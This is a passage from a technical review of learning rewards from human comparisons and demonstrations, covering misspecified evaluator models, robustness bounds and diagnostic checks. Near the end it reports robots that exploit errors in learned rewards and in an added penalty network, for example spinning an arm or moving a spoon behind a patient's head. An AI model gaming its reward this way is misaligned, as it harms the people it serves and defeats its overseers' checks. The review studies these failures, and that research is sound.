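| 5, 10, 30 and 50 cm | 4% |

In the second row, her demonstration is the worst available for someone who values clearance, so the program infers that she wants the mug close.

Freedman and colleagues simulated errors like these in four grid worlds containing lava and measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. The worst kind of error was the one in the table's second row, where the program includes a best option that the person lacked and leaves out some that she had. The average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the program's set contained all her options plus a better one that she lacked, the average loss was only 0.23. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes about the options did not change what the robot did.

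Some errors cancel out on average. If a person would choose the same option from either of two sets, swapping her real set with the one the program assumes turns any harm into an equal benefit, so the average loss is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. In these cases, assuming too many options helped slightly and assuming too few hurt slightly. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large set. This may be sensible when the person could have demonstrated the best path, but for the evaluator with the stiff arm it raises the probability the program gives to the correct answer only from 2% to 4%, because the program still treats the wide paths as options she turned down.

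The researchers drew most of the sets at random. They also tried a more realistic bias, in which the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, while the robot considered others too. This person had to demonstrate a long path through lava, and the robot lost 0.67 because of its resulting mistake. How often human demonstrators overlook options in this way is an open question.

### The other options on show

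Comparisons avoid the problem of hidden alternatives, because the program has a record of the options shown. But the other options shown can change which one a person chooses. Even with three or more options, the standard rule makes the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the rewards of A and B. Research on shoppers describes three exceptions to this rule.

*Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) describes the *compromise effect* in people choosing between a cheap product and a better, more expensive one. When a third product is added that is even better and more expensive, the middle one looks like a compromise, and more people choose it. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) notes that this can reverse people's preference between the original two. In the *attraction effect*, the added product is slightly worse than one of the originals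 in every respect, which makes that original more appealing. In the *similarity effect*, a product loses some of its buyers to a close substitute.

These effects could change the inferred exchange rate between clearance and time. Path A has 10 cm of clearance and takes 6 seconds, and path B has 30 cm and takes 10 seconds. An evaluator with weights of 1 per 10 cm and −0.5 per second likes them equally. Suppose she ranks them alongside a third path with 25 cm of clearance that takes 11 seconds. B is better than this path on both counts, and the contrast leads her to rank B above A 62% of the time. If the program is given her true weight on time and uses only the order of A and B, it infers that she would wait 2.5 seconds for 10 cm, when the true figure is 2. A third path slightly worse than A could have the opposite effect. If she then ranked B above A only 38% of the time, the inferred figure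 would be 1.5 seconds.

Now suppose she has to pick one path from A, B and a near copy of B. She might pick A half the time and each wide path a quarter of the time, although the standard rule predicts a third for each. The program would then infer that she would wait only 1.3 seconds for 10 cm. In all these cases, the bias depends on which extra options the designer adds, so a system that keeps adding the same kind of option will keep biasing the weights in the same direction. Showing only two paths at a time would remove the third option, though earlier paths might still influence a person who remembers them.

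### Putting the mechanism into the choice rule

If researchers know how people depart from the standard rule, they can replace that rule and keep the linear reward. Regret is hard to use in practice mainly because calculating it requires the best achievable total reward from every position, V, which changes whenever the weights do. Knox and colleagues approximate V using *successor features*. They take a set of ways for the robot to act and calculate beforehand the feature totals that each would collect from each position. They can then apply any candidate weights to these totals and take the highest resulting reward as the estimate of V. This is quick because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the feature totals don't have to be recalculated when the weights change.

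The other mechanisms need different additions. Gong and Zhang estimate beliefs as well as weights. A program that learns from demonstrations could restrict C to paths the person can physically make, and one that shows several options could let each option's value depend on the others. For each addition, the designer must either know something about the person or estimate it from the same answers. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that different combinations of weights and beliefs can explain the same ratings, so their result depends partly on the program's starting assumptions.

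A designer may also find that no single rule suits every question. A lottery win is a good outcome, but buying the ticket was probably a poor decision. Someone asked to judge a clip of a winning ticket could reasonably judge either the outcome or the decision.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) took the reverse approach and tried to change how people answer. Using the delivery game, they tried three ways of moving people towards either partial return or regret.

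The first approach was to display each clip's partial return or regret beside it. This works only as a demonstration, because calculating those numbers requires the reward that the program is supposed to learn. The second was to teach people how to calculate one of these quantities and have them practise using it. The third was to change the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

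The table shows how often the target rule correctly predicted people's answers with and without each intervention. The last column shows whether a reward learned from answers given with the intervention led to near-optimal driving more or less often than one learned from the control group's answers.

| Intervention | Target rule | Without | With | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
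| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Train people | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

In every control group in the table, people's answers fitted regret better than partial return. Training had a large effect on partial return, and rewording the question had a smaller but statistically significant one. Neither rewording nor training on a different game moved people significantly towards regret.

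Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider each clip's expected outcome. The question instead moved their answers significantly towards regret, which differs from the expected outcome in that game.

These interventions may simply have taught people the scoring rules better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that better understanding should have made answers fit both choice rules more closely. In the main experiments, each target rule best fitted the answers of the people the researchers had steered towards it.

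### Better values or tidier answers

The table shows that answers that fit the model better do not always produce better rewards. Training people on partial return raised the fit by 22 points, but the reward learned from their answers led to worse driving. When people trained on regret switched to a new game, their answers fit no better than the control group's, yet the learned reward improved.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure of partial-return training to the questions people were asked. Most clips were equally long, so even answers that followed the partial-return rule exactly could reveal little about the reward for each extra step. The same gap left the weight on time undetermined in the coaster example. When the researchers added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which only one clip reached the destination early, the learned rewards improved, which supports their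 explanation.

The improvements in the last column are also less certain than the changes in people's answers. The researchers judged them from graphs, without testing them for significance. Each group had only nine or ten people, except where the researchers displayed the quantities.

The researchers also told everyone how many points each outcome was worth, so driving well by the learned reward shows that the program recovered the point system, not anything the participants valued for themselves. After the switch to a new game, participants rated how often they agreed that the better path was the one their training favoured, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.6 for people trained on regret and 4.8 for people trained on partial return, even though the partial-return group gave the tidiest answers in the table, at 86.3%.

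A person can truthfully say which clip had better immediate outcomes while thinking the other showed better driving. If the program treats her answer as a report on immediate outcomes, it can still learn the right reward. The risk of learning the wrong reward is greater when people have no point system to consult. Someone who has learned to count seconds and centimetres may stop mentioning that a path makes her nervous. Her answers will then look more consistent because they leave out one of her concerns.

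Instructions that correct a mistake carry less of this risk. An evaluator who is told that the arm doesn't spill can still value whatever she likes. Gong and Zhang say the easiest use of what their program learns is to tell people about their biases, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask people which options they had. To find out whether training in a choice rule is equally harmless, researchers would have to let participants bring their own preferences and train only half of the participants. They could then show each person the behaviour learned from her answers beside the behaviour learned from someone else's, and ask in ordinary words which she would rather have.

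## Whether small errors in the evaluator model stay small

Any model of an evaluator will be at least slightly wrong, even one with better features, a more flexible reward or a more realistic choice rule. A designer can accept this if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward. If they can cause large ones, a program could predict an evaluator's answers to within a percentage point and still learn the wrong reward. Researchers have reported results supporting both possibilities. Some results are worst cases, in which researchers construct the most misleading evaluator or task they can, while others come from simulations. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers measure errors in the reward differently.

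### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose an evaluator's true weights are 1 per 10 cm of clearance and −0.25 per second, and the robot can carry the mug along five paths.

| Path | Clearance | Travel time | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 cm | 4 s | 1.00 |
| B | 100 cm | 43 s | −0.75 |
| C | 30 cm | 16 s | −1.00 |
| D | 20 cm | 13 s | −1.25 |
| E | 10 cm | 10 s | −1.50 |

The *weight error* is the distance between her true weights and the estimated ones. The *ranking error* is the share of the ten pairs of paths that the estimate puts in the wrong order. The *loss* is the reward she misses when the robot takes the path with the highest estimated reward.

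| Estimated weights | Weight error | Pairs ranked wrongly | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −0.20 | 0.05 | 1 of 10 | 1.75 |
| 1 and −0.50 | 0.25 | 6 of 10 | 0 |
| 2 and −0.50 | 1.03 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The estimate closest to her true weights is the only one that harms her. It understates her dislike of waiting by 0.05 per second, and path B takes 39 seconds longer than path A, so the error adds up enough to make the robot choose B. Weights of 1 and −0.50 change the order of the four worst paths but still rank A first. Weights of 2 and −0.50 are double her true weights, so they leave the robot's choice unchanged. The size of the weight error also depends on the units. With time in minutes, the first estimate would have an error of 3 instead of 0.05.

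A small weight error does limit the loss when the options have similar features. The robot prefers B only because B scores at least as high as A under the estimated weights, so A's true advantage must come from the error in the weights. The loss is therefore at most the sum, over all features, of the error in each weight times the difference in that feature. Here the limit is 0.05 × 39 = 1.95, close to the actual loss of 1.75. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large whenever the alignment is imperfect, but for weights of a fixed length this requires paths whose features can differ without limit.

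They also simulated three robot tasks with randomly drawn true and estimated weights. The correlation between alignment and the reward the robot earned averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. Random estimates are often far from the true weights, so we can infer little about small errors from this result. But Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, report a similar mismatch for good estimates in a driving simulation. Weights with an alignment of 0.999 gave a normalised return of 0.939, while weights with an alignment of 0.940 gave 0.981. Even an alignment of 0.350 gave 0.856, as we would expect from the flat maximum.

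An estimated reward can reverse a pair only if its error in the reward difference is at least as large as the true difference, so the ranking error depends on how many pairs are close. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) derives a bound from this fact. If the squared error in reward differences averages 0.01, at most 0.01/0.5² = 4% of pairs can have an error of 0.5 or more. If 95% of pairs also truly differ by at least 0.5, the estimate must rank at least 91% of pairs correctly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also favours measuring errors on pairs, arguing that we cannot be sure from comparisons alone that a person has a true numerical reward beyond the order of the options.

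### A nearly correct model that infers the wrong reward

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan study programs that infer a reward from demonstrations by maximum likelihood. The program assumes a rule that gives the probability of each action for any candidate reward, but the person follows a slightly different rule. Hong and colleagues measure the gap between the two rules by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. For a linear reward, those parameters are the weights.

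Their Theorem 2 gives a worst case for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering at any angle. For any set of demonstrations and any gap, however small, they construct a person whose rule for choosing actions stays within that gap of the assumed rule in every situation and for every reward. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. Every demonstrated action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the result does not depend on an unlucky sample.

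The construction cannot in general guarantee a squared error of half the largest squared distance. If the candidates run from 0 to 1 and the program infers 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.25. The construction can guarantee only about a quarter of the largest squared distance, but that is still a large inference error from an arbitrarily small error in the evaluator model.

In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the reward has a single parameter, θ. High numbers get more reward when θ is near 1, and low numbers when θ is near 0. The person follows the program's model of her, except that when θ is almost 0 she vastly overvalues a tiny interval of numbers around 1. The interval is so narrow that she still rarely picks a number inside it, so her real rule hardly differs from the model. But maximum likelihood uses the probability density at the exact number she picked,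 and when θ is almost 0, her real density inside the interval is enormous. If she picks 1, her real rule makes a θ near 0 the best explanation, but the program's model leaves out the interval, so the program infers a θ near 1.

With more demonstrations, the proof places one such interval around each action. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to coincide exactly with the actions in the data, and she would almost never take actions very similar to them.

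### When the error stays in proportion

Their Theorem 3 rules out such quirks by assuming *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The average covers the situations the person actually encounters and compares the two rules at her true reward.

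The bound follows from plotting the average negative log-likelihood under the assumed rule against the parameters, given unlimited data. The curvature makes this plot a bowl with the inferred reward at the bottom. Because the curvature is at least c, the plot at the true reward is higher than the bottom by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two rewards. The divergence is the gap between the plot's height at the true reward and the average negative log-likelihood of a perfect description of the person. No point on the bowl can be lower than the value for a perfect description, so the true reward is above the bottom by at most the divergence. Combining the two limits gives the theorem. Hong and colleagues require both rules to be log-concave, but with unlimited data this argument needs only the assumed rule to be.

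Because the bound applies to the squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the largest possible error. Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks. In one example, set in a three-by-three grid, moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. The probability of moving up therefore falls and then rises again as θ increases.

They bound the divergence by a multiple of the error in the person's beliefs about what actions do. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grid experiments, this multiple is 75,000. A bound this loose is of little practical use, so their experiments are better evidence of what usually happens.

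In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping off course or cared too little about later rewards. As they diverged further from the evaluator model, the error in the inferred reward rose, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a spacecraft-landing game, for simulated players who misjudged the engines and for players who were still learning.

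They then collected landing attempts from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people and changed the assumed rule gradually from near-optimal play to the imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell without sudden jumps as the assumed rule approached the human one.

These results are encouraging, but in each experiment the researchers inferred only one number, such as the reward for reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad. They did not test whether a small error in the evaluator model causes only a small error in the exchange rate between two features. They also moved the assumed rule directly towards the correct one, whereas someone improving a model of people may correct one bias and introduce another.

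*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that, when people are still learning, assuming only that their performance approaches the best possible over time is not generally enough to bound the error, because they may reveal too little about the options they avoid. Assuming that they choose better actions exponentially more often does give a bound.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

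The construction in Theorem 2 does not work for comparisons. A comparison has only two answers, so there is no narrow interval where an enormous density could go unnoticed. Making an answer much more likely noticeably increases how often the evaluator gives it, unless that answer was very rare to begin with.

The proof of Theorem 3 carries over to a linear reward under the Bradley-Terry model. The log-probability of an answer, log σ(w·Δφ), is concave in the weights w, but for a single query it curves only along that query's feature difference Δφ. The proof requires only that the average over all queries curve in every direction. The relevant c is the curvature of that average in its flattest direction, so it depends on which queries the evaluator answers.

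Suppose an evaluator has weights of 1 per 10 cm and −0.25 per second. The first query asks whether she would accept 2 extra seconds for 10 cm, and the second offers the same 10 cm for a different number of extra seconds. She accepts the first offer 1 percentage point less often than the evaluator model predicts from her weights, and the second 1 point more often. The table shows the weights the program infers with unlimited answers.

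| Price of 10 cm in the second query | Inferred weight on clearance | Inferred weight on time | Multiplier 2/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 seconds | 0.11 | +0.17 | about 4,600 |
| 6 seconds | 0.92 | −0.23 | about 44 |

The divergence is about 0.0002 in both rows. When the two trades require waits of 2 and 2.2 seconds, the evaluator should accept the one with the shorter wait slightly more often. The two small errors reverse that order, so the program infers that she enjoys waiting. With waits of 2 and 6 seconds, the same errors hardly matter. A designer can roughly estimate how much the planned queries will amplify such errors before asking any of them.

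Queries with obvious answers also make the loss flatter around its minimum. The factor σ(1 − σ), which scales each query's curvature, falls from 0.25 when the options are equally good to 0.045 when their rewards differ by 3.

Errors in measuring the features have a similar effect. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies comparisons in which the program computes the features from an inaccurate estimate of the robot's situation. The paper's error bound has a separate term for the resulting error, in addition to the usual term for having a limited number of answers.

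### When no weights are correct

These bounds assume that some true set of weights in the model matches the evaluator's preferences. If an evaluator stops caring about clearance beyond 30 cm, no such weights exist, so the best-fitting weights can't be compared with true ones.

If the program lacks a feature, the designer could still treat the weights on the other features as true. For the evaluator who worries about her elbow, the true weight on clearance would be 1, and her worry would count as an error in the choice rule. The bound still holds, but it helps little. Her worry changes many of her answers, so the divergence isn't small, and the error in the weight doesn't have to be small either.

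Kitch and Shah compare the evaluator's overall scores with the fitted ones, so they don't need the true weights. Their Proposition 4.1 covers evaluators for whom more of a feature is never worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the best model from a broad class has a squared error above a fixed constant for some of these evaluators. The class allows a curve for each feature, products of features and a final transformation of the total. The constant does not shrink as the number of features or score levels grows, and more data cannot help because the proposition already assumes the best fit.

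Proposition 4.2 makes a similar claim about rankings. It covers models that add up one curve per feature and then transform the total. For some evaluators, any such model misranks at least a constant share of all pairs. The proofs start from orderings that the models cannot reproduce. For example, suppose each path has a score from 1 to 3 for clearance and another for levelness, written in that order. An evaluator prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1) and (2, 3) to (3, 2). If f is the curve for clearance and g the curve for levelness, her preferences mean that

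f(1) + g(2) > f(2) + g(1) and f(2) + g(3) > f(3) + g(2).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling f(2) and g(2) leaves f(1) + g(3) > f(3) + g(1), so the model must rank (1, 3) above (3, 1). An evaluator who prefers (3, 1) can still consistently prefer more of each feature, but no sum of curves fits her preferences. Kitch and Shah repeat a similar pattern across the whole grid of scores. For the ranking result, they also add tiny differences so that the model misranks pairs from different parts of the grid.

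Both propositions describe worst cases in which evaluators are far from the model, so they do not show that a small departure has a large effect. Kitch and Shah describe the error as comparable to random guessing "up to constant factors", but the propositions leave the constants unspecified, so even a constant of 0.001 would satisfy them. In their hotel data, which give a better idea of a typical case, linear regression's avoidable error is 0.041 stars squared, or only about 0.003 when ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

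### The wrong kind of irrationality

Chan and colleagues compared the harm done by people's irrationality with the harm done by modelling it wrongly. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The program had to infer which of 64 candidate rewards each simulated person was pursuing in small random environments.

When the program knew how a person was irrational, it often learned more from them than it would have from a perfectly rational person. This happened for seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at least at some degree. In a driving example, a rational driver merged between two cars whether or not she cared strongly about speed. A short-sighted driver merged if she cared little about speed but started to overtake if she cared a lot, so the program could infer her preference from her driving.

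The program did much worse when it wrongly assumed that people were rational apart from random noise, and this mistake affected its performance far more than the kind of irrationality did. In some cases, it would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its initial reward estimates. For example, a person who plans only four steps ahead may head for a small nearby reward because she doesn't see a larger one farther away. The program assumes that she saw both and infers that the nearby reward is nearly as valuable.

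An approximate model was often good enough. The program usually did much better when it assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree than when it assumed random noise. It also did better than with random noise when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. These are typical results for simulated people in small environments. They fit the proportional errors that Hong and colleagues found, since getting the degree slightly wrong is a smaller error in the model than assuming the wrong kind of irrationality.

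### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about inferring rewards from behaviour. They criticise Hong and colleagues for using squared distance, which counts a doubled reward as an error. Squared distance also places two tiny rewards with opposite signs close together, although they rank all behaviours in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's own measure removes the parts of a reward that cannot affect the ranking of behaviours, then rescales both rewards to the same length. It runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite rewards.

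A wrong value of β does no harm by this measure, as the pair had already shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). This matches the result for comparisons, where β only changes the scale of the weights. But any error in the *discount factor*, the number by which a person multiplies a reward for each step she has to wait for it, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, however small the error is. The same is true of any error about how actions change the environment.

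For example, if the program assumes a discount factor of 0.99, it could add 990 points for entering one spot on the desk and subtract 1,000 for leaving it a step later. Under that assumption, the later loss is worth 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 on entry, so the two cancel and no behaviour can reveal the addition. But if the person's discount factor is 0.98, the loss is worth only 980 when she enters, and every visit to the spot earns 10 points. With larger additions, even a tiny error in the discount factor can make these leftover points outweigh everything she cares about.

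This is a worst case over every conceivable reward. A reward that is linear in clearance and travel time would rule it out, because no pair of weights can add a bonus for entering one spot and a penalty for leaving it. Hong and colleagues rule it out by assuming that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards could help, but point out that the true reward must still be among them.

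Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous rule linking rewards to behaviour is safe against small changes in the behaviour. The problem arises when people are almost indifferent. Suppose an evaluator's only weight is 0.02 per 10 cm of clearance, so she picks the wider of two paths 50.5% of the time when they differ by 10 cm. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.5%, the program infers a weight of −0.02. This is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's measure, because the inferred preference is reversed. But the weight is off by only 0.04, and she loses only 0.02 for each 10 cm of clearance the robot gives up. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the bound of Hong and colleagues. She would lose much more if the robot could move the mug a long way, since the loss grows with the range of options.

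### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. They report how well the rewards predicted new comparisons and how often robots trained on these rewards succeeded.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
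|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing behaviour higher than the successful one, so the training procedure was not at fault. In the reaching task, the joints happened to move slightly faster in the good examples, so the network gave speed a small positive value. The robot then folded its arm and spun much faster than in any of the examples. A small error multiplied by a very large change in a feature produced a large loss, as in the choice between paths A and B.

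The feeding robot made a different mistake. In most of the examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reduce the spoon's signed position relative to the mouth instead of its distance from the mouth, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head kept raising the reward. A linear reward that used the signed position as a feature could fail in the same way.

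Two of the four kinds of error tested in the simulated evaluators' answers made the robots perform far worse, even though the learned rewards predicted new comparisons at least as well as rewards trained on perfect answers. Success at feeding also fell from 97% to 4% when the reward network could not observe one feature, the food on the spoon. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so this information was needed to learn the reward, not to control the spoon.

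Tien and colleagues show that learned rewards can go wrong in fairly ordinary tasks, even when the evaluator is not designed to mislead the program. They selected tasks in which this happens, so their results do not show how common such failures are. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) addresses the same problem by asking evaluators for their reasons as well as their choices.

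Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the training examples. A second network estimated how far it had strayed, but the robot learned to exploit errors in that network too, which made its performance even worse.

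## Whether the data can show what is wrong with the model

Tien and colleagues showed experimentally that a reward can predict new comparisons accurately and still make a robot fail. Designers have better checks than predictive accuracy. They need these checks first to test whether an evaluator judges as the model assumes, and then to identify which assumption is wrong. The second task is much harder, because evaluators who violate different assumptions can give exactly the same answers.

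### How accurate a perfect model would be

Suppose a linear reward predicts 75% of an evaluator's answers. This is a poor result if she always answers the same question the same way, but it may be the best possible if she often contradicts herself. The *noise ceiling* is the best accuracy any model could reach, given her inconsistency. A designer can estimate it by asking her some questions twice.

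If she picks the first option of a query with probability p, the best prediction is her more frequent answer, which is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Two independent answers agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)². Solving for the larger of p and 1 − p gives

ceiling = ½ [1 + √(2a − 1)].

If her answers to a query agree 61% of the time, the ceiling for that query is 73%.

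If the evaluator answers each query only twice, the designer has to average over many queries, which leaves uncertain how accurately any model could predict her answers. Suppose her two answers agree on 75% of queries. The ceiling on accuracy is 85% if she is equally noisy on all of them, but 75% if she is certain about half and picks at random on the rest. Repeating each query more times narrows this range.

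Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six pairs of patients that were repeated in every session with the layout shuffled. The larger of their two studies included 52 people who gave at least 300 answers each. People gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs chosen to be easy, and 86% to 88% of the time on three chosen to divide people. These figures are slightly too high to serve as ceilings on a model's accuracy, because even someone who tossed a coin on all 20 showings of a pair would give their most common answer 59% of the time on average.

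The linear model in Cousins and colleagues' kidney studies had an accuracy of 90%. That would be well below the ceiling on easy pairs and above it on divisive ones, so the designer has to measure the ceiling and the accuracy on the same mix of queries.

A model can predict an evaluator's answers as accurately as the data allow and still misrepresent what she wants. If she cares about travel time but never notices it, her answers will consistently ignore it, and a model that also ignores it will predict them as well as possible.

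### Patterns in the errors

When an evaluator gives ratings, the designer can examine the *residuals*, the differences between her ratings and the fitted ones. Suppose the evaluator who stops caring about clearance beyond 30 cm rates seven paths that differ only in clearance, and the designer fits a straight line to the ratings.

| Clearance | Her rating | Fitted rating | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
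| 0 cm | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| 10 cm | 1 | 1.14 | −0.14 |
| 20 cm | 2 | 1.64 | +0.36 |
| 30 cm | 3 | 2.14 | +0.86 |
| 40 cm | 3 | 2.64 | +0.36 |
| 50 cm | 3 | 3.14 | −0.14 |
| 60 cm | 3 | 3.64 | −0.64 |

If her preference were linear, the residuals would be random scatter, but here they rise and then fall. Ramsey's RESET test (1969) checks for such patterns by adding powers of the fitted ratings to the regression. If the linear model is right, these extra terms should explain nothing. In this example, the squared fitted ratings explain 92% of the residual variation.

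Kitch and Shah point out that a failed RESET test does not show what shape the model should have instead. The designer can plot the residuals against candidate terms, such as the product of two features, but then has to revise the model and test it again, possibly many times.

RESET can also miss a serious misfit. Suppose an evaluator prefers a large clearance when the arm moves fast and a small one when it moves slowly, and she rates equal numbers of paths with each combination of speed and clearance. Least squares gives both features a weight of zero, so every fitted rating is the same and its square cannot explain any of the remaining variation in her ratings. A plot of the residuals against speed times clearance would reveal the problem, but with ten features there are 45 such products to plot.

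These checks need more data when evaluators make comparisons, because each answer is only a yes or a no. The designer has to group similar queries and compare the predicted share of each answer with the actual share.

Researchers often skip such checks, as Jones and colleagues (2025) found in the survey of biomedical papers mentioned earlier.

### Comparing the linear model with a flexible one

A designer who does not know which pattern to look for can fit a neural network to the same features. If the network predicts new answers better than the linear model does, the answers depend on those features in some way that the linear model leaves out.

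Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, applied this idea to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot save everyone. They used about 15 million choices, each between two groups of pedestrians. Their linear model had a value for each of 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, and penalties for making the car swerve and for pedestrians crossing illegally. They then added features in four rounds.

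| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Round 1: contrasts such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| Round 2: further contrasts | 76.4% |
| Round 3: combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| Round 4: combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

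The network was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate on average than the linear model with both kinds of feature, but the linear model made large errors on some dilemmas. In one, the car could kill a person who was crossing illegally or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. The linear model predicted that 70% of people would choose to kill the person, but only 30% did. Its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal.

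Large differences between the model's predictions and people's answers can help show where the model is wrong, but they may also come from faulty data. The largest difference came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 answers were to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% of people chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues treat the 99.4% result as noise. Chance alone cannot explain it, because the sampling error for 649 independent answers is less than 2 percentage points. A fault in collecting the data seems more likely.

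They looked instead for the largest differences between the linear model and the network. If y is a person's answer, f the true probability of that answer and g the linear model's prediction, then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + noise variance.

Replacing y with the network's prediction removes the noise but adds the network's errors. With enough data, those errors do less damage than the noise did.

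This search suggested the first new feature, a bonus for saving humans when the other group consists of animals. By the fourth round, the weighted sum matched the network. Searching through errors can turn up coincidences, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings in new experiments. One finding was that people did not extend the full bonus to criminals. In the new experiment, when the car would hit either a person or a dog, participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people.

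The remaining 3.6-point gap to the last row probably overstates what the models missed, because Agrawal and colleagues calculated that row from the same answers it was meant to predict. A dilemma that only one person answered would therefore count as perfectly predictable.

When data are scarce, comparing a linear model with a neural network can fail to show that the linear model is wrong. On small subsets of the Moral Machine answers, the linear models predicted better than the neural network, even though they still lacked the same features. Having too few answers may also explain why neural networks did no better than the linear model in Cousins and colleagues' kidney studies.

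With millions of answers, even a trivial misfit is statistically significant, so the designer has to judge how large the errors are and where they occur. A misfit in pooled data can also come from disagreement between raters, as with the two raters whose opposite preferences about length looked like a threshold when their answers were combined.

### Repeating a scene or only its features

A network also cannot use a feature that the program does not measure. If the program does not measure the distance to an evaluator's elbow, the network and the linear model may predict equally well and both fail to account for her concern about it.

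The designer can expose this fault by repeating some scenes exactly and others only in their measured features. Suppose path A is better than path B by 1 on the measured features, and the evaluator's worry about her elbow adds a random amount to this difference in each scene, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Her answers agree 72% of the time if she sees the same pair twice, but only 54% of the time if she sees two different scenes with the same measured features. The gap shows that something unmeasured affects her choices, but she or the designer still has to work out what it is.

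The two rates are equal if the unmeasured feature never varies separately from the measured ones. This happens, for example, when her chair stays in the same place and a path's clearance and travel time determine how near the path comes to her elbow.

### Checking each correction

Suppose an evaluator pushes a robot arm holding a mug away from her body, and the robot has no feature for that distance. Her push also happens to lower the mug, so the usual program infers that she wants the mug closer to the table. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) try to prevent this mistaken inference by estimating β for each correction.

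They assume that people avoid wasted effort. For each push u, the program finds the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. It then estimates

β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. In a simple two-dimensional case, suppose the robot knows only about height, so sideways force is wasted as far as its features are concerned. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways gives a β of 4, while a push of 3 units down and 4 sideways gives about 0.06. Both lower the mug by the same amount, but the second was probably not about height.

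To learn how to interpret β, Bobu and colleagues recorded corrections from 12 people whom they had told what to correct. With these data, the program can estimate the probability q that a new correction concerns a feature the robot has. It then updates the weights by

new weights = old weights − αq × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path),

where α sets the size of the step. The minus sign appears because these weights measure costs. The usual method sets q to 1, so it learns fully from every push.

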